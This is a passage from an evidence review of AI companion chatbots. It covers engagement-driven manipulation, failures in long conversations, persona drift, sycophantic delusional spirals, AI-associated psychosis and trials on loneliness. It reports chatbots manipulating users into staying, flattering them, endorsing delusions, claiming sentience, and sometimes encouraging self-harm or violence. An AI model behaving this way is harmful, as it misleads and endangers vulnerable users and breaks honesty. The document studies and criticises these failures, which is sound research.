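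Manipulation can also backfire. Messages in which the companion begged or grabbed the user's arm made people much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. After one of the experiments, participants complained on Reddit, unprompted, that the companion was clingy and possessive, and one compared it to an abusive former partner. A company that measured engagement over a month instead of an evening would detect some of this reaction. If resentment cut the guilty goodbye's engagement score from 0.7 to 0.4, λ would have to exceed 1 for that reply to win. With an engagement score of 0.2 or below, it would never win.

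That protection covers only behavior that users notice and dislike. The curiosity hook kept people in the conversation longest and did the fictional company no measurable harm, even though participants recognized it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Sycophancy made people more willing to return. If a chatbot treated 2% of its users badly and the rest well, as in the simulations, its average retention might look excellent.

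Retention is some evidence that users value a companion, but it cannot show whether the companion helps them or flatters them. A provider could learn more by asking users a week later whether they were glad they had kept talking, or whether they had made up with the person they had complained about. Their answers could still be influenced by the system if they had been talking to it all week.

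## What goes wrong in long conversations

Many safety tests give a chatbot one worrying message and grade the reply. A chatbot can do well on these tests and still fail someone who talks to it every evening for a month, partly because even a small error rate adds up over many messages. If a chatbot handles 99% of difficult messages properly, and each reply is independent of the others, its chance of getting through 300 of them without a mistake is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Replies in a real conversation aren't independent, and one bad reply can make another more likely.

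### How earlier messages shape later replies

A language model continues the text it is given, so its reply to a message depends on what came before. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have stopped sleeping because they are close to a breakthrough in physics. If this is their first message, the chatbot will probably suggest rest. If the chatbot has called the theory historic and itself a co-discoverer over the previous 200 messages, it will likely continue in the role of excited research partner and encourage them.

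Starting a new chat may not help if the software has stored a note that the user is working on a major discovery, because the new conversation then starts with that premise but none of the reasons to doubt it.

Users also adapt, tending to drop subjects that got a cool response and return to those that got a warm one, so the chatbot may receive more and more of the messages it handles badly. A fixed list of test questions can't reproduce this adaptation.

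OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

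### How newer models perform

OpenAI has since reported progress. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations that it had picked because they were likely to cause failures. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that a further update had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the rates behind these improvements. If the 50% refers to the share of safe replies, the second test must have been much harder than the first, because a 95% rate can't grow by half.

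Outside researchers have found large differences between models. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 excerpts of real conversations, most of them about 20 messages long, from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The model under test wrote its own reply to each user message, and another model judged that reply. GPT-5.4 showed delusion-linked behavior, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious, in 15.6% of the relevant replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4 Turbo, older than both, showed it in 32.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64.1%, and a version of Grok 4.20 in about 70%. Within a family, the bigger model was sometimes worse. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, expressed attachment to the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

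The researchers then added earlier messages from the same conversations before the excerpts. With 350 more messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A longer history might contain more bad replies for the model to imitate, so the researchers adjusted for that. After the adjustment, each extra 100 messages still raised delusion-linked behavior by about 4 percentage points and expressions of attachment by about 6, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

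These tests reach models through the interface for software developers (the API), and people who use the ChatGPT app may see different behavior. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another model playing a troubled or conspiratorial user, and pasted half of them by hand into the ChatGPT website. On the website, GPT-4o produced about three times as much harmful behavior per turn as GPT-5, which still flattered users and rarely pushed back. Through the API, GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly as it did on the website, while GPT-5 did slightly better. GPT-4o's referrals to outside help on the website peaked at the fourth turn, which fits OpenAI's hotline example. The researchers also tested one API endpoint twice, two months apart, and its behavior reversed completely.

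A long conversation can also give a model more evidence that something is wrong. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month. In the messages, a stressed and isolated man progressed from odd experiences to psychosis, losing touch with reality. Four trained psychology students rated whether each reply treated his experiences as possible signs of illness.

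| Model | First treated it as possible illness | Did so consistently | Days it advised a break from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | From day 5 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | From day 10 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | From day 21 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Day 21 | From day 22 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | From day 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Never | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | 0 |

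GPT-5.1 Instant identified the problem in the first week, but it presented itself as the man's helper and never suggested that he step away from it. Responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models became more emotionally supportive as he got worse and never described what was happening as illness. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the first to intervene, but Sterna and colleagues call its response premature because on day 3 the man had reported only mild oddities, and someone told so early that they need a psychiatrist may just switch to another chatbot. Each model had only one conversation, and the man's messages were the same whatever the model said, so the test could not capture how a user and a model adapt to each other.

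### Persona drift and the Assistant Axis

During a conversation, a model can gradually move away from the character it is meant to play, usually a helpful assistant. This is called persona drift. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure it inside three openly available models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers instructed each of three models to play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations over each role's answers to give the role a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, then found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters to evaluators and consultants, with the model's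 ordinary assistant character close to the consultants.

The Assistant Axis, v, is the average position of the ordinary assistant minus the average position of the roles. For a reply with activations h, the product h·v measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment. To check that the direction affects behavior, the researchers pushed the activations along it as the models wrote. When pushed away from the assistant end, the models more readily claimed to be the person they were playing, and a stronger push often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing them toward the assistant end led to fewer harmful answers to prompts designed to get around their safety training.

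Lu and colleagues next had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether an AI has experiences. Users' disclosures of vulnerability and demands that the model describe its inner life caused drift, while practical questions prevented it.

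The measurements only partly support the idea that drift has its own momentum. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So a model seems to move mostly because the conversation has moved, and it can also come back. In one case, a prompt had Qwen play a broker of inside information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it returned to the assistant range and then refused half the time when asked about getting a fake passport. A lonely person confiding in a companion has little reason to switch to the kind of ordinary request that might bring the model back.

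Across roles, distance from the assistant correlated moderately with harm (0.39 to 0.52), but leaving the assistant range is not harmful in itself. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gives more harmful answers. In one test conversation, a simulated user who believed the AI was becoming conscious mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen, by then far from the assistant end, replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers replayed the same user messages but kept the activations within the normal range, Qwen replied more cautiously, which is good evidence that the internal shift contributed to the bad replies. However, all three models are weaker than the leading commercial ones, and 15 turns is short compared with months of daily use.

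### How agreement can produce false certainty

A delusional spiral also requires a person whose confidence keeps rising. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows that this person need not be reasoning badly.

A simplified example shows how this works. A woman thinks there is a 20% chance that she has discovered something important, and she asks a chatbot about it. She assumes it is an honest but imperfect judge that would agree with her 70% of the time if she were right and 30% of the time if she were wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, she should multiply her odds by 7/3 each time it agrees. Her odds start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. After five agreements they are 0.25 × (7/3)⁵, or about 17.3, which is a probability of about 94.5%.

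| Agreements so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief | 20% | 36.8% | 57.6% | 76.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |

But this chatbot would have agreed with her even if she were wrong, so its agreement is not evidence and she should still be at 20%. She does the arithmetic correctly, but she mistakes the chatbot for a source whose agreement depends on whether she is right, and she counts its five answers as five separate opinions.

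In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user starts undecided between a true and a false claim. In each round she states an opinion, with a probability set by her current belief. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which favors one claim over the other by 3:2. With probability π it replies sycophantically, choosing or inventing whatever evidence best supports what she has just said. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. If she happens to lean toward the false claim early on, she voices it more often, gets more support for it, and leans further, even though the chatbot isn't trying to persuade her of either claim.

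The researchers ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each rate of sycophancy (π) and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. If each piece of evidence shifts the odds by 3:2, reaching that level takes only 12 more pieces for the claim than against it. Users almost never became that sure with an impartial chatbot. This became significantly more common when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it happened in half of the conversations when all of them were. A chatbot that made things up at random misled users less often than a sycophantic one, because what it made up didn't depend on what they had said.

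Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. They first restricted the chatbot to true statements. Spirals became rarer but were still more common when the chatbot was more sycophantic, because a chatbot can mislead by choosing which truths to mention. For example, it could tell someone who fears vaccines about every real bad reaction and none of the studies that found no link to autism.

The second remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic and let her estimate how much. This helped more, but spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above that range, spirals became less common because constant flattery is easy to spot. With both remedies together, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot once a fifth of replies were sycophantic. A sycophantic chatbot that stated only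 true facts misled an informed user more than one that invented evidence, probably because selective facts leave fewer signs of bias.

The researchers describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, but that is only true inside the conversation. The simulated user has no friend to ask, never looks anything up, and can't get bored and leave. A real person who reasons less well but has a skeptical friend may be safer than the ideal reasoner. The model is therefore most relevant to people who have stopped checking with anyone else, and it can't be used to estimate how many such people there are.

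### Conversations from people who were harmed

The best evidence about real delusional spirals comes from people who shared their conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm, or whose families did. Many of the users joined through a support group, and journalists referred others. When the researchers could identify the model in a conversation, it was usually GPT-4o.

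The researchers drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. A language model applied the codes, and people checked a sample of 560 messages. The model matched the majority human judgment 77.9% of the time, so small differences in the results mean little. For suicidal and violent thoughts, two researchers read every message the model had flagged and discarded the errors.

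More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, and in 21.2% it misrepresented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may prolong conversations, or it may appear in conversations that were already absorbing.

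The chatbot responded inconsistently to people in crisis. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, which happened in 69 messages, it discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts toward others, which happened in 82 messages, it encouraged those thoughts a third of the time and discouraged them in only 16.7% of cases.

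Some of these spirals spread over many chats. One user had the chatbot write a ritual text describing its personality, then pasted it into new conversations to bring the character back. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, so a safeguard triggered only by very long chats could miss a spiral like this. Another user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

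These percentages don't describe ordinary chatbot use. The researchers recruited people who had been harmed and left out logs with no sign of delusion, so the sample can't show how common spirals are. The study also had no comparison group, and chatbots may well flatter people who never become deluded.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs from the same 19 people to study whether the person or the chatbot was leading the other. They fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. The effect sizes below are on a logarithmic scale, so a value of 1.09 means the odds that the next message is delusional roughly triple.

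| Influence | Strength at first | Turns until half has faded | Average built up over the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's message had by far the strongest immediate effect, as in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but it mostly faded within a turn or two. Over a whole conversation, the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages had the largest influence. Reducing sycophancy alone might therefore not be enough. A chatbot also needs to be able to contradict itself after a bad reply, and single-message tests don't check for that.

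The model fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. The chatbot's delusional messages helped to predict the user's later ones, but this does not prove that the chatbot caused them. Someone who is sleeping less each night might become more delusional whatever the chatbot writes, and some of that decline could appear in the model as the chatbot's influence.

### Cause, amplifier or theme

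News reports call these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a recognized diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) instead uses "AI-associated psychosis", because nobody has established that chatbots cause the condition. The chatbot might have caused an illness that the person would not otherwise have had, amplified one that was already present or developing, or only supplied the theme of an episode that would have happened anyway. The last possibility has historical precedent. As early as 1919, psychiatrists were describing patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and delusions have since drawn on radio and television.

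Individual cases rarely establish what role a chatbot played in someone's delusions. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a hospital with delusions of grandeur after exchanging thousands of messages with chatbots over three months. Their replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever, a racing heart and fluctuating confusion, and had not slept for a week, so there were several other possible explanations. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) reports on a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings alone with an AI system only after he had started treatment, which had limited success. Because his illness clearly came first, the chatbot can't have been its original cause, but it could still be a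 reason for his poor recovery.

The view that chatbots amplify delusions fits a third case better. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on excerpts of a chatbot's messages to a man in his thirties. Drugs had brought on his mania, but the chatbot appeared to support his delusions. It also contradicted medical advice, which a radio that features in someone's delusion can't do.

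The most useful clinical evidence from 2026 comes from *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study with comparison groups. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at one American medical center, from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 73 people with a psychotic disorder whose notes discussed AI, and sorted them by the role AI played.

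| Role of AI in the patient's notes | Patients | In their first psychotic episode | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use made the psychosis worse | 28 | 60.7% | 27.5 |
| AI appeared in a delusion, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 28.5% | 36.5 |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 17.6% | 29 |

The middle group shows that AI can be the theme of a delusion without any recorded conversation with a chatbot. People in the first group were younger than those in the middle group and more often newly psychotic than those in either of the other groups. If AI were only ever a theme, these differences would have no obvious explanation.

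The high share of first episodes does not establish that the chatbot was the cause. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before, so most had a history of mental illness even if they were new to psychosis. Early psychosis can also bring sleeplessness, withdrawal and a search for hidden meaning, any of which might lead someone to use a chatbot at night. And a clinician trying to explain a first episode may ask more about recent habits than one treating a familiar patient. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, had become the object of the delusion in six, and had triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in three. They based these judgments on doctors' notes and used categories that nobody has clinically validated.

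Of the study's 28 cases, 24 appeared after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The timing fits the model's record of sycophancy, but more than half of the study period falls after the release, and many more people were using chatbots by then.

The idea that chatbots amplify psychosis, rather than cause it, has the best support so far, though that support is limited. It fits the mechanism proposed in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026), in which a user's vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. But *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that existing reports can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis or even make it worse. Showing that a chatbot made it worse would also require a comparison with other ways of responding. Contradicting a delusion often fails too, so a chatbot that disagreed might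 have done no better.

Simulations can make that comparison. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), adjusting a chatbot's replies to signs of delusion in simulated users' messages substantially reduced the escalation. Mehta and colleagues point out that trying to induce delusions in real people would be unethical. Researchers could instead follow people at risk of psychosis over time, with dated chat logs alongside their medical records. Such a study could show whether symptoms began before or after heavy chatbot use, and whether people whose chatbots challenged them did better than similar people whose chatbots agreed with them.

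## What studies show about loneliness, dependence and human relationships

Delusional spirals are extreme cases. For most people who use a chatbot for company, the main questions are whether it makes them more or less lonely and whether it adds to their time with other people or replaces some of it. Experiments have found relief right after a conversation, little change over several weeks, and a small improvement when people gave up AI for two weeks. The researchers compared different things, so these findings conflict less than they seem to.

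### Why heavy users are lonelier

People who use chatbots heavily tend to be lonelier than people who use them lightly. That alone doesn't show that chatbots cause loneliness, because lonely people have more reason to use them.

A survey can make a helpful chatbot look harmful if lonely people are more likely to use it heavily. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely people become heavy users, but only a tenth of the others do. Of the 180 heavy users, 100 are lonely, or 56%, compared with 12% of everyone else, even though the chatbot has had no effect on anybody. If 20 of those 100 people then stopped feeling lonely because of the chatbot, 44% of heavy users would still be lonely, compared with 12% of everyone else.

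Loneliness seems to lead people to chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries up to four times over a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, between 26% and 30% of participants in each survey reported using chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions. Four months later, people who had felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more.

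The study also found the reverse: people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. But that result depended on a single question. With a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection, though low connection predicted more chatbot use. Even when one change comes before the other, a third factor may cause both. Depression, for example, could lead someone to talk to a chatbot and, months later, to feel isolated. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

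People who seek company from AI also differ from other adults in age and in how heavily they use AI. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, before starting an experiment. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most used a general-purpose chatbot, and only 5% used a product designed for companionship. People who had used AI in these ways were younger on average, and heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to be among them. Comparing heavy and light users therefore also means comparing people of different ages and habits, which is why experiments assign people to groups at random.

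### What the ChatGPT trial randomized

In a large early trial, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

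The assigned mode and topic had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use, meaning that chance could explain any differences. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever group they were in. But the researchers had randomized only how people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about. Participants decided for themselves whether to stop after five minutes or carry on for an hour, and someone having a bad month might well carry on. The finding about heavy use therefore can't show that the use caused the worse results, just as a survey couldn't, even though it comes from a randomized trial.

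The associations were also small. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) note in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that the coefficients were no larger than about 0.06, where zero means no association, and may reflect only slight changes in people's lives. Across all nine groups, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialized slightly less. Because every group used ChatGPT, neither change can be attributed to it, and either could reflect the time of year.

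*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports on the same trial, so the two papers shouldn't count as two trials. It also includes a study of ordinary use, in which the researchers used software to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, so an average across all users could miss a serious effect on that group. It is hard to tell from the conversations alone how users were faring, because a person who writes about sadness every night may be getting worse, getting better or simply keeping a diary.

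### Relief after a conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) provides the main experimental evidence that companions help. Two of its six studies looked for mentions of loneliness in real conversations and app reviews. The next two measured people's loneliness before and after they talked to a companion, one in a single session and the other over a longer period, and found that it fell. A comment in the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes the relief as on a par with that from human interaction.

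The fifth study tested whether feeling heard explained the relief, comparing a full companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simpler chatbot that could do only basic tasks. People who answer the same questions about loneliness before and after talking to a friendly chatbot can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. In the sixth study, the researchers therefore asked only afterward, and again found the effect.

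These results are good evidence that an AI companion can make someone feel better for a while. A person who is awake and miserable at 3 a.m. may value that even if the relief doesn't last. But feeling less lonely just after a conversation doesn't mean the person has more friends or will feel less lonely next week. Showing a lasting benefit would require a longer trial, with a comparison group that also does something pleasant every day.

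### Replika compared with word games

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a questionnaire about friendship, belonging and support), or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

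On days 7 and 14, the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company, support or someone to talk to, by about half a point on a five-point scale. The gap had closed by day 21. The researchers interpret this as a stronger desire to connect with other people, but the questions don't specify human company, so using Replika might equally have made people want to use it more.

The researchers also studied anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or consciousness, to something that isn't human. People who wanted company more at the start anthropomorphized Replika more (a correlation of 0.40, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Those who anthropomorphized it more said it had affected their social lives more (0.52). Initial loneliness did not predict anthropomorphism. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that people who see a chatbot as humanlike use the same mental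 habits with it as they do with people, and may carry those habits back into their human relationships.

The researchers think this may be cause for concern, but the participants who anthropomorphized Replika most were also the most likely to say it had helped their relationships. Their scores on the social health questionnaire showed no such pattern. These participants may have noticed a benefit that the questionnaire missed, or they may have liked Replika and rated it generously throughout. The researchers didn't randomize how humanlike Replika seemed, so the trial can't establish that anthropomorphism caused anything.

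Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using the app, compared with 62% of the word-game players. So a companion isn't especially habit-forming for people whom researchers assign to use one. People who download one because they want it may react differently.

### A chatbot compared with a stranger

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a 2026 trial, led by the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li, in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks doing one of three daily tasks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the drop at about 9%.

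Sam improved people's mood more than journaling did, which fits De Freitas and colleagues' results, but the better mood did not lead to lower loneliness after two weeks. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students expressed far less toward Sam than toward each other. Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can care for someone else. The psychologist Nicholas Epley, discussing chatbot research in Fortune (2026), offers the related explanation that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person.

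The result may also have simpler explanations. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the human pairs met briefly in person before they started texting, and that a third exchanged contact details afterward. The human partners therefore offered a possible friendship on the same campus, which Sam could not. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, so no treatment could have reduced their loneliness much. The trial shows that a chatbot is a poor substitute for a classmate, but many people who use companions don't have a classmate to text.

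### Wanting a companion without benefiting from it

Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, which is a direction in a model's internal activations, like the Assistant Axis. Adding the vector as the model wrote made it more likely to joke, express emotion, claim personal experiences and show interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers created five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, with strengths from −1 to +1, where 0 left the model unchanged. In a test with 297 people, the changes were noticeable and steady, and they barely reduced the coherence of the writing.

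The 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers also chose at random whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first six rows use 100-point scales, and the last two use standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores vary. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average.

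| What people reported | Difference with relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 points |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| They felt connected and understood | +10.3 points |
| They were sad when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| They relied on it between conversations | +2.7 points |
| They wanted AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
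| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

Liking, attachment and the desire for future companionship were highest when the chatbot's warmth was set to a strength of about 0.5. They were lower at the maximum, where people may have found the chatbot's claims of a human life off-putting. The researchers also scored 100 commercial models on the same scale. The typical 2025 release was at about 0.3, and scores had been rising each year toward the strength that produced the most attachment.

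Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, since people can keep wanting a thing they enjoy less and less. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, partly because they had grown to like the cold versions more. Over the same month, people felt increasingly sad at the end of conversations, especially with the warm versions, and felt less understood. A company that tests a new personality in single conversations will overestimate how much people will enjoy it after a month.

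After a month of conversations with the chatbot, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to it, and 44% did. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups.

The researchers also sorted people by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot rose or fell. They classed 23% as showing signs of dependency because these people wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, but about a quarter would fall into that category if both trends were random and unrelated. The comparison between chatbot versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one extra person showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed personal matters, it was one extra person for every 11. Neither figure is a rate of addiction, since people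 can fit the category without any damage to their lives.

Mood improved about 2.5 points more right after talking with the warm versions, but this advantage shrank over the month. Four weeks of use produced no measurable advantage in emotional health, with an uncertainty of about 0.05 standard deviations either way. Even an effect at the edge of that range would move an average person only from the 50th percentile to the 52nd or the 48th.

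People who discussed personal matters came to rely on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, but ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 SD. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had only one conversation, while the politics group's was better. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the emotional conversations may have used up time without doing direct harm. The result is a reason to doubt that talking about feelings with a general chatbot works like therapy. It is also a reason to doubt the paper's broader statement that AI use had no benefit, since the randomized comparison shows only that a warm chatbot was no better for people than a cold one.

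### Taking AI away

Most trials give people a chatbot, but *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people stop using one. The researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

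The group that gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the group that gave it up for one day, by 0.10 SD. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile for loneliness to the 46th. The two-week group also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact. Emotional state and overall well-being did not change significantly.

Few of these people were using ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that practical questions are often a reason to talk to someone. A person who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe might call their mother and end up talking about other things too. Only 7.7% of responses to an open question mentioned turning to people instead of AI, and 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives.

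There are several reasons for caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI may have expected to become more sociable and answered accordingly. The two-week group could also earn $80 for complying, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were doing better than those who stayed, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit, although the researchers got similar results after adjusting for dropouts. According to the abstract, time spent socializing increased significantly, but the average difference between the groups fell just short of significance. The gap did widen significantly over the two weeks.

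Two weeks after the experiment, people in the longer group were still 0.16 SD less lonely. They said they were using AI less, but usage records shared by some participants showed no significant difference between the groups. The lasting effect may therefore have come from something other than using less AI, such as a renewed habit of calling friends. The benefit was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it, which counts against treating time spent as the measure of harm.

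### A year with AI companions

A trial of a few weeks can't follow a relationship that takes months to form. Guingrich and Graziano describe earlier studies with contrasting results. Croes and Antheunis asked 118 people to have seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks, and found that people liked it less and confided in it less over time. Skjuve and colleagues followed 28 new Replika users for 12 weeks and found that relationships developed gradually, much as they do between people. The two studies looked at different products, and the Replika users had chosen the app themselves, whereas the Mitsuku participants had been told to get acquainted with the chatbot.

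*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about a year, by which time 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. Among the 331 who continued, the number whose descriptions of their relationship with the chatbots included companionship rose from 173 to 217. Romantic relationships remained uncommon, at about 3% to 4% of descriptions. For some people, heavy use seems to come before companionship. Those who used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to be confiding in them and using them for companionship a year later, even after accounting for how much they had done so at first.

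People who used the chatbot more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as time with the chatbot replacing time with people. The associations are modest. Someone one SD above average in intensity of use would be expected to fall at about the 43rd percentile for in-person contact instead of the 50th. The part of the link between use and well-being that ran through in-person contact was about 0.02 SD, or less than one percentile point.

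The order of events is also uncertain. The researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as current chatbot use. Someone who moved to a new city, saw fewer people, felt worse and then turned to Character.AI would look the same in the data as someone who stopped seeing friends because of the chatbot. Chatbot use in the first survey had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. Almost 63% of the original participants did not return for the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Those who returned had been less intensive users and had lower well-being than those who did not. The researchers corrected for the differences they had measured.

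### Why the results differ

The table leaves out the surveys and shows what each experiment compared.

| Experiment | Comparison | Length | Loneliness or social health |
|---|---|---|---|
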